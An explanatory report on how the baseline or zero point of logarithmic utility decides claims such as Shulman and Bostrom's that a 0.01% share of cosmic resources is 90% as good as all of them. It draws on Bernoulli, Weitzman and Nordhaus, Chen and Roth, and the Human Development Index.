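# Zero point and baseline in logarithmic welfare: what a small share of vast resources is worth

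## What does it mean to say that a tiny share is nearly as good as everything?

Logarithmic utility is the assumption that a person's welfare rises with the logarithm of their resources. Economists use it as a simple model of diminishing returns, in which an extra $1,000 matters a great deal to someone who lives on $1,000 a year and hardly at all to someone who lives on $1 million. Multiplying a person's resources by a given factor adds the same amount of welfare whatever the starting level. A tenfold rise in income from $1,000 to $10,000 therefore adds as much welfare as a tenfold rise from $10,000 to $100,000, although the first is an increase of $9,000 and the second an increase of $90,000.

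Under this assumption, a tiny share of enormous resources could be worth nearly as much to its holder as the whole. Someone who holds a ten-thousandth of a vast fortune is only four tenfold steps below the owner of all of it, and may be a great many steps above bare survival. Whether the share is worth nearly as much as the whole depends on the level of resources from which one starts counting the steps.

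In this report, a "welfare unit" is the gain from multiplying one person's resources by ten, so welfare is measured in base-10 logarithms. Doubling someone's resources adds about 0.30 welfare units. Many economists prefer natural logarithms, and dividing their results by 2.303 converts them to welfare units. With either kind of logarithm, the value of one more dollar is inversely proportional to the dollars a person already has, so a dollar is worth a hundred times as much to someone with $1,000 as to someone with $100,000.

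Part of the support for this shape comes from surveys. *Logarithms and Total Utilitarianism*, an essay on population ethics, relies on the finding that self-reported happiness varies with the logarithm of income, both between countries and among individuals within a country. These surveys cover only incomes that people actually have, so they cannot settle whether the same relationship holds for people a billion times richer than anyone alive.

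### Baseline, zero point and endowment

A logarithm measures how far apart two levels of resources are in welfare. To say how much welfare somebody has, one must also choose a level at which welfare counts as zero. Call that level the baseline, b. The welfare of a person with resources x is then

W(x) = log₁₀(x/b),

which is zero when x equals b and negative when x is smaller. The table gives the welfare of four people, first with a baseline of $1,000 a year and then with one of $10,000.

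| Yearly income | Welfare units, baseline $1,000 | Welfare units, baseline $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0 | −1 |
| $10,000 | 1 | 0 |
| $100,000 | 2 | 1 |
| $1,000,000 | 3 | 2 |

Changing the baseline subtracted one unit of welfare from every row, which left the differences between rows the same but changed their ratios. The person on $100,000 has two thirds of the welfare of the person on $1 million in the middle column, but only half in the last column.

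The baseline is an amount of resources, and it depends on which condition of life is chosen as the zero point, such as death, a life barely worth living, or the standard of living people have today. If someone chooses a life barely worth living, and thinks that life on $1,000 a year is just that, their baseline is $1,000 a year.

The last term is the endowment, meaning all the resources to be divided. In the largest case, it is everything humanity could reach. *Universe's resources*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines this "cosmic endowment" as the stock of physical resources in the universe currently accessible to humanity. The Sun's energy output is a much smaller endowment, but still immense by present standards.

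### Three policies

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2020) puts a number on the idea that a tiny share might be nearly enough. The paper is about conscious software and what humans might owe it. Shulman and Bostrom call a being a super-beneficiary if it is "superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources", and they list nine ways a digital mind could become one. It might run thousands of times faster than a brain, and so fit thousands of years of experience into one year. It might also need far less energy. In one example, the energy that sustains a human for a month would sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. Digital minds could also reproduce by copying, as fast as people can build the hardware to run them.

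Such minds would put humans in an awkward position. On a simple utilitarian view, Shulman and Bostrom observe, humans ought to hand over everything and let humanity perish once it is no longer useful. A policy that looked only to the welfare of existing humans would be just as costly to the digital minds. They therefore compare three ways of dividing the endowment:

- (A) humans receive 100% of resources;
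- (B) super-beneficiaries receive 100%;
- (C) super-beneficiaries receive 99.99% and humans 0.01%.

A total utilitarian, who ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare, would prefer B. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that C is about 99.99% as good by that standard. This follows if value grows in proportion to resources, as it does when twice the resources support twice as many equally happy minds. This section concerns their second judgement, that humans might lose less than a tenth of the value by giving up 99.99% of the resources. From "an ordinary human perspective", they write, C "may also be 90+% as desirable" as A, given the astronomical wealth that digital minds would make possible.

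The word "may" matters because neither author presents the figure as a result. Bostrom and Shulman nevertheless kept it in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), which repeats the three policies and both percentages almost word for word.

They use the percentages to argue for compromise before anyone knows which side will prevail. Making both A and B less likely and C more likely seems attractive to them, for example as a hedge against moral error or as plain realpolitik. Suppose a deal takes one percentage point of probability from A, another from B, and gives both to C. If B is worth nothing to humans, they gain whenever C is worth more than half as much to them as A. Humans could therefore easily accept the deal if C is worth 90% of A, but would do better to refuse it if C is worth only 30%.

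### How small the share is

A ten-thousandth of everything reachable is still a great deal. The essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, citing a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, puts the number of reachable galaxies at about 4 billion. If galaxies were all alike, policy C would leave humans about 400,000 of them. If that share were split equally among 8 billion people, each person would get about twelve quadrillionths of everything reachable.

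That is more than the smallest individual share Bostrom and Shulman consider, which is one quadrillionth of the accessible universe for every person. They include this among the minimum levels for which they think a plausible case exists. They also suggest, though they regard it as harder to defend, that existing humanity should control something like 10% of all natural resources and wealth. This seems slightly at odds with the three policies. Ten per cent is a thousand times the human share under C, but if C already achieves over 90% of the value of A, the increase can add less than a tenth of A's value. They may have been thinking of control or fairness, where the share itself matters rather than the welfare it provides.

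*Convergence and Compromise*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes a bargain in which people with common-sense values receive the Milky Way and a group of total utilitarians receives every other accessible galaxy. Both groups end up with a future very close to the best they could have had. The Milky Way is one galaxy in 4 billion, a share 400,000 times smaller than the one in policy C. But the example assumes from the start that a common-sense utopia achieves most of the achievable value, so it illustrates the idea but does not independently support it.

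*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues instead that getting only a tiny share of the cosmic endowment would be a serious loss, even though life could be as good as that share allows. With little matter, individuals could never grow into minds as powerful as the AIs in charge, and in the very distant future, when usable energy runs short, a civilisation with a small stock would have to shrink or stop sooner. Much of this disagreement comes from different ideas of who "humans" are. The essay is concerned with "the future of humanity", meaning all the minds that will ever descend from present civilisation, and more resources allow more of those minds. Shulman and Bostrom invoke an ordinary human perspective, which suggests they have in mind people considering how well their own lives would go.

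The second question requires a constant number of people, because adding people can raise total welfare without adding resources. With 100 units of resources and a baseline of one unit, ten people with ten units each have one welfare unit each, or ten in total. Twenty people with five units each have about 0.70 each, or 14 in total, which is 40% more. How far total welfare can rise this way depends on the baseline. The number of humans therefore stays fixed throughout, they share equally, and the endowment is the same size under A and C. Each person then has a ten-thousandth as much under C as under A. With logarithmic utility, that is a loss of exactly four welfare units per person, regardless of population size.

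### What the 90% is a percentage of

In the passage, Shulman and Bostrom don't specify a utility function or a zero point, and they describe the size of the endowment only as "many orders of magnitude greater than current totals". *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, an essay for the research group Arb Research, objects that the paper doesn't explain how it gets from a very rich economy to the figure of 90%. The essay suggests that they may have had diminishing marginal utility in mind, meaning that beyond some high standard of living, further resources help people little. It also notes that Bostrom's earlier paper "Astronomical Waste" allowed that future technology might offer humans new, resource-intensive ways to live extremely well, in which case extra resources would still matter. Both statements are tentative, and the essay finds no outright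 contradiction between them.

Diminishing returns can take many forms, and the logarithm is one natural reading of what Shulman and Bostrom meant. It is simple, it fits the survey evidence fairly well, and others have used it for similar arguments. Eric Drexler's *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024), for example, uses it to argue that a thousandfold growth in resources would weaken the motive to fight over shares. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* instead considers people whose returns on food, shelter and luxuries fall steeply, while their returns on other things, such as simulations of themselves, do not fall at all. To the extent that people want things whose returns do not fall, a ten-thousandth of the resources gives them a ten-thousandth of what they want.

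Even with the logarithm granted, the 90% does not follow. The difficulty takes three lines:

1. To call C 90% as good as A is to divide one amount of welfare by another, and both amounts need a zero to be measured from.
2. The logarithm gives the difference between C and A, four welfare units per person, and supplies no zero.
3. The percentage therefore depends on a choice of zero point, which Shulman and Bostrom leave unstated.

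Temperature has the same feature. Twenty degrees is twice ten in Celsius, but the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Shulman and Bostrom state the general principle in their discussion of how to compare the strength of different beings' preferences. In the standard theory of choice under risk, one can add a constant to a utility function, or multiply it by a positive one, without changing any choice it recommends. Multiplying leaves percentages unchanged, but adding a constant changes them, and moving the baseline of a logarithm adds a constant. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* treats a similar figure more cautiously, adding "if applicable" to its definition of a near-best future as one with at least 90% of the value of the best feasible future.

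A gamble makes the role of the zero point clearer. If C is exactly 90% as desirable as A, a person who maximises expected welfare should be indifferent between a guaranteed C and a gamble with a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of the zero point. If the zero point is death, most people would presumably keep C, so "90+%" sounds about right or even too low. If the zero point is their current life, losing would leave them no worse off than they are today, so more of them would gamble on A, even though A and C are the same in both cases.

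A weaker claim avoids the problem. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*, a plain-language companion to the Arb Research essay, leaves out the 90% and reports that the bargain might give humans "a very high standard of living". This could well be true, and it doesn't require a zero point. But a very high standard of living might still be a small part of what humans could have had, and Shulman and Bostrom's 90% is a claim about how large that part would be.

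Policy B in the paper's list, under which humans receive nothing, cannot be the zero point of a logarithmic welfare scale, although it is an obvious candidate. A person loses one unit of welfare each time their resources shrink to a tenth, and this can happen any number of times without the resources ever reaching nothing.

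## Why does the logarithm have no value at zero, and how have people repaired it?

If the baseline is $1,000 a year, a person living on that income has a welfare of zero. Cutting their income a hundredfold, to $10, lowers their welfare to −2, and each further hundredfold cut lowers it by another two units. If someone proposes −50 as the welfare of having nothing, any positive income below 10⁻⁴⁷ dollars a year would have a lower welfare than having nothing. The logarithm of x tends to minus infinity as x tends to zero, and it has no value at zero itself.

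Near zero, the logarithm assigns changes in welfare to differences that don't matter in anyone's life, such as whether a person has a last billionth of a cent. Anyone who wants to use it for people who might end up with nothing has to change the formula near zero, and different changes imply different answers to how bad it is to have nothing.

### Bernoulli's beggar

The Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli encountered this problem in 1738, in a Latin paper on gambling and insurance translated into English as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954). He assumed that a small gain in wealth, dx, adds utility in inverse proportion to the wealth x a person already has, so utility rises by c·dx/x, where c is a constant that fixes the unit. Adding up these gains from a starting fortune a gives c·log(x/a). Bernoulli's zero is therefore the person's starting wealth. This is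 harmless when one person is weighing a gamble, because only changes in fortune matter, but it gives a beggar and a banker the same welfare before they gamble.

Somebody who owns nothing has no place on this curve. Bernoulli dealt with this by counting as wealth anything that can satisfy a want, including the capacity to earn, so that nobody possesses nothing "unless he starves to death". He thought this capacity was the most valuable thing most people have, and he included "the beggar's talent". A man who gets ten ducats a year by begging would hardly accept fifty ducats on condition that he never beg or earn again, since he would die once he had spent them. If he would accept no less than a hundred, his wealth is a hundred ducats. A man deep in debt, who would ordinarily be said to own less than nothing, might demand a thousand.

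Bernoulli's answer is sensible for the people he had in mind, but it only moves the infinite loss from an empty purse to starvation. He accepted the consequence and wrote that a man who risks his entire fortune "acts like a simpleton", however much he might win. By his formula, someone with a fortune a and an even chance of winning g should stake at most ag/(a + g), which is always less than a. For the beggar with 100 ducats and a prize of a million, the limit is 99.99 ducats, which leaves him a hundredth of a ducat, or about nine hours' income from begging. Few people would think that keeping back so little makes the difference between a prudent man and a simpleton.

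A measure of welfare can have diminishing returns and still give zero wealth a finite value. Bernoulli quotes a 1728 letter in which the Geneva mathematician Gabriel Cramer suggested that satisfaction might grow with the square root of wealth, so that 40 million ducats please a man twice as much as 10 million. Under this rule, too, each further ducat is worth less than the one before, and the first sliver of a ducat is worth enormously more than a later one. But the square root of zero is zero, so having nothing has a finite value.

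### Four repairs

Two quantities help to compare the repairs. Marginal utility is the welfare that one more dollar adds. Relative risk aversion is the percentage by which marginal utility falls when a person's resources rise by one per cent. Its formula is −xW″/W′, where x is the person's resources, W′ is marginal utility and W″ is the rate at which marginal utility changes. The plain logarithm has a relative risk aversion of 1 at every level of resources, so a person who becomes twice as rich values an extra dollar half as much. If relative risk aversion is 2 at every level, they value it a quarter as much. If it is 0 at every level, an extra dollar is always worth the same to them, and they will take any bet that gains money on average.

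| Change to the logarithm | Welfare | Marginal utility | Relative risk aversion | Welfare with nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | log x | 1/x | 1 | no value |
| Floor at D | log(x/D) above D, 0 below | 1/x above D, 0 below | 1 above D | 0 |
| Constant outside | log(x/b) | 1/x | 1 | no value |
| Subsistence level subtracted inside | log(x − s) | 1/(x − s) | x/(x − s) | no value |
| Constant added inside | log(1 + x/k) | 1/(x + k) | x/(x + k) | 0 |

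(The marginal utilities are for natural logarithms. For welfare units, divide them by 2.303.)

The simplest repair is to stop using the logarithm below some level D, the **floor**, and to give everyone at or below it the same welfare. If D is the level at which people starve, this is a reasonable description of death, since a dead person is no worse off for having had $3 instead of $4. The welfare lost by losing everything then depends on D. A person on $1,000 a year would lose one unit if the floor is $100, two if it is $10 and three if it is $1. The floor also reverses Bernoulli's advice in the case where he was firmest, because someone already at the floor has nothing left to lose and should take any gamble that offers some chance of a gain.

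Writing log(x/b) instead of log x subtracts log b from everybody's welfare. This leaves marginal utility, risk aversion and the infinite loss at zero unchanged, so strictly speaking it repairs a different fault, which is that log x has a baseline nobody chose. Welfare is zero at one dollar a year if x is measured in dollars a year, and at one cent a year if x is measured in cents. The constant b replaces this accidental baseline with one that readers can see and dispute. Which condition of life b should represent is a separate question.

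One repair is to subtract a subsistence level s inside the logarithm, which gives log(x − s). This assumes that people need s merely to stay alive and that only what they have beyond it contributes to welfare. The infinite loss then comes at s instead of at zero, and the function has no value below s. It also makes people near subsistence more averse to risk. If s is $500 a year, relative risk aversion is 1.1 for someone on $5,000, 2 for someone on $1,000 and 6 for someone on $600. Halving an income of $1,000 lowers welfare by 0.30 units under the plain logarithm but by an infinite amount under this one. For people with a great deal of money, s hardly matters. The function still needs a baseline, because without one its zero lies one dollar above subsistence if the unit is dollars and one cent above it if the unit is cents.

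Adding a constant inside the logarithm gives log(1 + x/k), which is finite for every x from zero up and equals zero when x is zero. People often treat this as the logarithm with a small technical correction. The table shows how large the correction is when k is $1,000 a year.

| Yearly resources | log(x/k) | log(1 + x/k) | Relative risk aversion of log(1 + x/k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | no value | 0 | 0 |
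| $10 | −2 | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| $100 | −1 | 0.041 | 0.09 |
| $1,000 | 0 | 0.301 | 0.50 |
| $10,000 | 1 | 1.041 | 0.91 |
| $100,000 | 2 | 2.004 | 0.99 |
| $1,000,000 | 3 | 3.000 | 1.00 |

Far above k, the shifted logarithm nearly coincides with the plain one. For anyone whose resources are vast, k therefore acts as a baseline, and choosing it is the same kind of decision as choosing a baseline. Far below k, the shifted logarithm is almost a straight line, so going from $10 to $100 multiplies welfare by about 9.6, nearly as much as it multiplies the money. An extra dollar is then worth only 9% more to a person with $10 than to a person with $100, compared with ten times as much under the plain logarithm.

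Subtracting s makes poor people more averse to risk than the logarithm implies, and adding k makes them less averse. Neither change follows from the evidence that led people to use a logarithm. If self-reported happiness follows the logarithm of income down to the poorest people surveyed, k must be well below their incomes, or the curve would visibly straighten. This gives a rough upper limit for k. The surveys give no lower limit, because they include nobody who lives on a cent a year, and the lower k is, the worse it is to have nothing.

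### How a change of units changes the answer

The same constant appears in research on the effects of policies. Economists who evaluate a job-training programme often want its effect in per cent, so they average the change in the logarithm of people's earnings. When some people earn nothing, many researchers instead use log(1 + Y), where Y is earnings, or a similar function called the inverse hyperbolic sine. Chen and Roth (2022) proved in *Logs with zeros?* that the result then depends on the units of Y. If the programme changes the share of people who earn nothing, a researcher can get an average effect of any size above zero by choosing the units.

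Suppose, for example, that a programme raises the share of people in work from 50% to 60%, and everyone in work earns $10,000 with or without it. The programme takes a tenth of people from nothing to $10,000 and leaves everyone else's earnings unchanged. If earnings are measured in dollars, each person in that tenth gains log(1 + 10,000), or about 4, so the average effect across everyone is 0.40. In cents, each of them gains about 6, and the same programme has an average effect of 0.60. Its average effect is 0.10 in thousands of dollars and 0.0004 in millions of dollars.

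When the numbers are large, multiplying the outcome by a factor changes the estimate by approximately the logarithm of that factor times the change in the share of people above zero. Here the factor is 100, its logarithm is 2, and the share rises by a tenth, which gives the difference of 0.20 between dollars and cents. If the programme had left the share of non-earners unchanged, switching units would barely have moved the estimate. A rise from zero to positive earnings has no defined percentage, so the value it gets in the estimate depends on the choice of units.

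To see how much this mattered in practice, Chen and Roth found 17 papers in the *American Economic Review* since 2018 that used the inverse hyperbolic sine, 10 of which they could replicate. In 5 of the 10, multiplying the outcome by 100 changed the estimated effect by more than its original size. In one of these, an experiment in South Africa that gave people certified test results to help them find work, the estimate rose from 0.20 to 0.45. The estimate changed by less than 10% in only three papers, and in all three the treatment had almost no effect on the share of zeros. Results with log(1 + Y) were similar.

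Changing the units has the same effect as changing the constant k. Measuring x in cents instead of dollars turns log(1 + x) into log(1 + 100x), which equals 2 + log(0.01 + x), and the 2 drops out of any comparison. Anyone who writes welfare as log(1 + x) with x in dollars has therefore set k at one dollar, perhaps without noticing. Consider a donor who can either raise one person from nothing to $1,000 a year or raise another from $1,000 to $100,000. With k at one dollar, the first gift adds 3.0 welfare units and the second adds 2.0. With k at $1,000, the first adds 0.3 and the second adds 1.7. The better choice depends on k, which somebody may have added only to keep the computer from returning an error.

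Welfare has one advantage over these estimates. If people's welfare really had the form log(1 + x/k), k would be a fact about them, a definite number of dollars that would convert into cents like any other sum. The arbitrariness comes from not knowing k. Chen and Roth similarly allow a researcher who knows the right utility function, in a particular unit, to use it. They recommend that anyone else who wants to capture diminishing returns state how much the step from zero to one is worth compared with a percentage gain higher up, and they accept that researchers will disagree about the figure.

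Applied to welfare, their advice is to keep log(x/b) for everyone who has something and assign a number, say −5, to having nothing. This works only if anyone with something has at least a hundred-thousandth of b. The logarithm gives a person with less than that a welfare below −5, so they would be better off throwing away what they have. A floor at a hundred-thousandth of b removes this anomaly, and choosing −5 and choosing the floor then express the same judgement.

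### Taking minus infinity at face value

Another option is to leave the function alone and accept the infinite loss. The economist Martin Weitzman examined where this leads in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). From published estimates, he derived roughly a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming over about two centuries, and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates", and his argument depends on the difficulty of knowing such probabilities at all.

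Let consumption today be 1, and let Y be the natural logarithm of future consumption, so that a large negative Y is a disaster. If economists knew that Y followed a bell curve and knew how wide the curve was, the probability of a disaster would shrink faster than its harm grew, and the expected harm would be finite. But they have to infer the width from a limited number of observations, few of which are of disasters. Allowing for that uncertainty gives the curve fatter tails, where probabilities shrink only like a power of Y. Meanwhile, marginal utility grows exponentially as Y falls. For logarithmic utility, it is 1 divided by consumption, so it is ten times as large when consumption falls to a tenth. Exponential growth eventually exceeds any power, so the expected marginal utility of future consumption is infinite. Taken literally, this result implies that people today should be willing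 to give up almost everything for one more guaranteed unit of consumption in the future.

Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem. It applies to any utility function whose relative risk aversion stays above some positive number at every level of consumption, as the plain logarithm's does. The shifted logarithm's relative risk aversion falls to zero as consumption does, and its marginal utility never exceeds 1/k, so adding a constant inside the logarithm prevents the infinity.

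Weitzman kept the figures finite by setting a floor on consumption. He supposed that consumption below a level D means death, with a utility of zero, and he inferred D from how much people would pay to reduce the risk of catastrophe. If relative risk aversion is 2 and people would demand 1% more consumption to accept a one-in-ten-thousand risk of death, D is about a hundredth of present consumption. If they would demand 10% more, D is about a thousandth. He thought that people might well demand more to accept a risk to civilisation than a risk of an individual's death, and nobody knows how much more. As that amount rises without limit, D approaches zero and the figures become infinite again.

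The climate economist William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under conditions that many uncertain situations do not meet. In a later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he objected to the infinite loss itself. Suppose an asteroid has a tiny chance of leaving humanity with zero consumption, and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should spend the money even if the probability is 10 to the power of minus one million. Since societies do tolerate tiny risks when prevention is ruinously expensive, Nordhaus proposed treating near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely undesirable.

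The same objection applies to the bargain between humans and digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom's compromise makes it less likely that humans receive nothing. Under the unrepaired logarithm, cutting that chance from 30% to 1% would be worth nothing to humans, because 30% and 1% of minus infinity are both minus infinity. Only eliminating the chance would have any value, so the theory cannot guide anyone in negotiating a compromise.

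Nordhaus also pointed out that the theorem does not include policy. If some asteroids are too big to deflect, the harm they would do, however large, is no reason to spend more on deflection. He compared the theorem's requirements with two databases of past collapses in consumption, and the tails did not seem fat enough to produce an infinite loss.

With the plain logarithm, a chance of very low consumption need not make expected utility minus infinity. Nordhaus reports an example from the economist John Geweke in which the logarithm of consumption follows a bell curve of unknown centre and width. Expected utility is then minus infinity for every constant level of relative risk aversion above 1, but not for the logarithm, where the level is exactly 1. Logarithmic welfare falls only linearly with the logarithm of consumption, and the probabilities of very low values shrink fast enough to keep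 the average finite. The value of one more guaranteed unit of consumption is still infinite, as in Weitzman's theorem, and so is the loss if there is any chance of exactly zero consumption.

In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman agreed that society would not pay an infinite amount and that almost any device can remove the infinity, such as a different utility function, a floor, or a cut-off in the probabilities. He objected that the resulting finite number depends heavily on which device the economist picks. He added that Nordhaus used the same family of utility functions in his own models, so rejecting it for extreme cases only showed how much those models depended on a choice of formula.

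Nordhaus seems right that the infinity is no guide to what anyone should pay, and Weitzman seems right that removing it requires a judgement. How much that judgement matters depends on risk aversion. At a relative risk aversion of 2, lowering the floor from a hundredth of present consumption to a thousandth makes the loss from total ruin ten times as large. With the logarithm, the loss rises only from two welfare units to three. A one-in-a-million chance of ruin then lowers expected welfare by two or three millionths of a unit, whereas without a floor it outweighs everything else.

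## Which conclusions depend on the baseline, and which do not?

Doubling a person's income adds 0.30 welfare units, however bad it is to have nothing. People can therefore disagree about the floor or the baseline and still agree about a great deal. Temperature is a guide to what they can agree on, because temperature scales also have different zeros.

Suppose a pan of water warms from 10°C to 20°C while a kettle warms from 10°C to 30°C. The kettle has warmed by twice as much as the pan, and this is still true in Fahrenheit, where the pan gains 18 degrees and the kettle 36. But the claim that water at 20°C is twice as hot as water at 10°C holds only in Celsius. For temperature, the right ratio is the one in kelvins, because the kelvin scale starts at the lowest possible temperature, about −273°C. In kelvins the two temperatures are 293 and 283, so the warmer water is about 3.5% hotter.

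Celsius and Fahrenheit are interval scales. Their zeros are conventions, so only differences between temperatures can be compared as ratios. Kelvin is a ratio scale, like length or weight, because its zero is the lowest possible temperature. We can therefore say that one temperature rise is twice another on any of these scales, but that one object is twice as hot as another only on the Kelvin scale.

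The logarithm measures welfare on an interval scale, which has no natural zero. Saying that one life contains twice as much welfare as another therefore requires a zero point from some other source.

### Why choices under risk leave the zero open

People's choices between gambles don't determine the zero point. Economists usually derive utilities from such choices, using a method that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. Suppose Ana prefers living in a house to a flat, and a flat to a tent. We can arbitrarily assign the house a utility of 1 and the tent a utility of 0, then ask her what chance of getting the house, and otherwise the tent, would be exactly as good to her as getting the flat for certain. If she answers 70%, the flat has a utility of 0.7. If her preferences are consistent, these numbers predict which gambles she will choose.

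Giving the house a utility of 1 and the tent 0 was arbitrary. If we gave the house 50 and the tent 20 instead, the flat would get 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 20 = 41. Ana's choices are the same on both scales, but the flat has 70% of the house's utility on the first and 82% on the second.

If every utility u is replaced with ku + c, where k is positive, the expected utility of any gamble becomes k times its old value plus c, because the probabilities add up to one. The order of the gambles stays the same, so Ana's choices can't reveal c or k. Because choices don't reveal k, Shulman and Bostrom think that comparing the strength of two beings' preferences requires a further assumption to put them on a common scale.

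### What happens when the baseline moves

With the logarithm, changing the baseline from b₁ to b₂ changes c and nothing else. The proof takes two lines:

log₁₀(x/b₂) = log₁₀(x/b₁) + log₁₀(b₁/b₂)

log₁₀(x/b₂) − log₁₀(y/b₂) = log₁₀(x/y) = log₁₀(x/b₁) − log₁₀(y/b₁)

The added term in the top line contains no x, so everyone's welfare changes by the same amount. That amount cancels in the bottom line, where one person's welfare is subtracted from another's. A change of baseline therefore does not affect rankings, differences, or ratios of differences, but it does change ratios of welfare levels.

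| Comparison | Baseline $1,000 | Baseline $10 |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare at $10,000, $100,000 and $10 million a year | 1, 2 and 4 | 3, 4 and 6 |
| Gain from $10,000 to $100,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Gain from $100,000 to $10 million, as a multiple of that gain | 2 | 2 |
| Welfare at $100,000 as a percentage of welfare at $10 million | 50% | 67% |

Many practical questions depend only on differences in welfare. A donor can add 0.30 welfare units by raising one person's income from $1,000 to $2,000, or 0.26 by raising another's from $50,000 to $90,000. An investor should be indifferent to a bet with an even chance of doubling or halving their wealth. These results don't depend on the baseline, and neither does the loss of four welfare units per person if humanity gets a ten-thousandth of everything instead of all of it.

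### Comparisons that need a zero

The share of welfare kept is the welfare from a small share of the resources divided by the welfare from the whole endowment. Because this is a ratio of welfare levels, it needs a baseline.

Multiplying welfare by something else, such as years of life, also requires a zero point. Suppose one person lives 40 years on $100,000 a year and another lives 90 years on $10,000. With a baseline of $1,000, the short rich life contains 2 × 40 = 80 unit-years of welfare and the long modest one contains 1 × 90 = 90. With a baseline of $10,000, the figures are 40 and 0. The short life ranks higher once the baseline exceeds about $1,585, because raising the baseline subtracts the same amount of welfare from every year, so the longer life loses more.

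Gambles with death raise a similar difficulty, because death is not a level of income and the curve doesn't assign it a welfare level. Suppose death counts as zero, and someone on $10,000 a year can take a dangerous job that pays $100,000. If the baseline is $1,000, surviving in the job raises their welfare from 1 to 2, so they should accept up to a 50% risk of death. If the baseline is $10, it raises their welfare from 3 to 4, so they should accept at most a 25% risk. The lower baseline adds two units to the welfare of everyone alive but leaves death at zero. If death also moved up by two units, the advice would stay the same, because the baseline affects it only by changing the distance between death and the person's current life.

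The baseline matters when a choice affects how many people will exist. If N people share resources R equally, their total welfare is N × log(R/(Nb)), where b is the baseline. Changing b changes each person's welfare by the same amount, so it affects the total more in a larger population. Total welfare is highest when each person has about 2.718 times the baseline. With $1 million a year to divide and a baseline of $1,000, the best population for a total utilitarian is about 368 people on $2,718 each. With a baseline of $100, it is about 3,679 people on $272 each. If the population were instead fixed at 368, dividing the money equally would be best whatever the baseline.

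### A gamble can replace the zero

Ana's answer about the flat was a percentage, and it did not depend on any choice of zero. The same method gives a meaning to the claim that one outcome is 90% as good as another. Let A be the best outcome, W the worst, and C something in between that a person can have for certain. Let p be the chance of A, with W otherwise, that would be exactly as good as C. Then

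u(C) = p × u(A) + (1 − p) × u(W),

and solving for p gives

p = (u(C) − u(W)) / (u(A) − u(W)).

The result is a ratio of differences in u. Adding a constant to u changes neither difference, and multiplying u by a positive number scales both equally, so the ratio stays the same.

With logarithmic utility, p equals log(C/W) divided by log(A/W), so W replaces the baseline b. If A is $1 million a year, C is $100,000 and W is $1,000, p is two thirds. If W is $10,000, p is one half. Setting the baseline at $1,000 or $10,000 and dividing the welfare level at C by the level at A gives the same results. A percentage of welfare therefore has a clear meaning once someone specifies W.

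W must be an outcome with finite utility. As its resources shrink towards zero, p rises towards 100% for every C. In the same example, p is 83% if W is one dollar a year and 93% if W is a billionth of a dollar. If W is zero and the logarithm has not been modified to give zero a finite utility, any income seems as good as $1 million. A percentage close to 100 can therefore come from an extreme choice of W as well as from an excellent C.

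A reasonable objection to using gambles in this way is that people's answers depend on how they feel about risk as well as on how well off they expect to be. Someone might think that C secures three quarters of the possible gain in welfare, yet refuse a 90% chance of A because they hate to gamble. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether utilities derived from gambles also measure welfare. If welfare is logarithmic and people maximise its expected value, as the calculations here assume, the share of the gain that C secures equals the chance of A that people would consider as good as C. Otherwise, Shulman and Bostrom's "90+%" could be true of welfare and false of gambles, or the reverse.

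With the gap between A and C fixed at four units, the percentage for their policies depends on how many units lie between C and W.

### The Human Development Index

A choice of baseline affects one of the best-known statistics in the world. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes the Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, schooling and national income per person. According to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025), each component gets a score between 0 and 1, and the index is the cube root of the product of the three scores. Income enters as a logarithm, on the ground that each extra dollar expands people's capabilities by less. For a country with income Y, measured in 2021 dollars adjusted for local prices, the score is

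log(Y/100) / log(75,000/100).

The $100 minimum is a baseline, and UNDP calls the minimums "natural zeros". The $75,000 maximum is an "aspirational target", and income above it adds nothing to the score.

Benin had an income of $3,806 per person in 2023, about 5% of the maximum, but its income score was 0.55, more than half the top score. This score is a share kept in the sense above. It would have been 0.46 with a minimum income of $300, and 0.73 with a minimum of one dollar.

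Because the index multiplies the income score by the health and education scores, the baseline can change how countries rank. For example, suppose two imaginary countries have incomes of $1,000 and $3,000 per person, and the product of the health and education scores is 1.6 times as high in the poorer one. The poorer country then ranks first whenever the richer country's income score is less than 1.6 times the poorer country's. Changing the baseline changes the ratio between the income scores, but changing the maximum does not, because it appears only in the divisor they share.

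| Minimum income | Income score at $3,000 divided by income score at $1,000 | Country with the higher index |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 1.37 | the poorer |
| $100 | 1.48 | the poorer |
| $163 | 1.61 | the richer |
| $300 | 1.91 | the richer |

The two swap ranks at a minimum of about $160. The table includes a row for $163 because UNDP used that minimum in 2010, before settling on $100 the following year. If nothing else had changed, the pair would have swapped ranks between those two annual reports.

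Something similar happens to real countries. Kula, Moyer and Panday (2025), in *The Sensitivity of the Human Development Index to Assumptions about Income*, recalculated the index for 188 countries from 2016 data, lowering the minimum income from $100 to $50 and raising the maximum to $129,916, the income of Qatar. The Central African Republic moved from last place to ahead of Niger. Both countries were far below either maximum, so only the change in the minimum could have caused the swap. The published scores imply that income per person was about $890 in Niger and $590 in the Central African Republic, and that lowering the minimum by two dollars would have been enough to swap them.

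When the minimum income was halved, three quarters of countries moved by at most one place, and the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.9996. Most countries' incomes are so far above $100 that their scores rise by only a small proportion, and countries with similar incomes gain similar amounts. The ranking is therefore fairly robust to the choice of minimum, but a statement such as "Benin has 55% of the top income score" is not.

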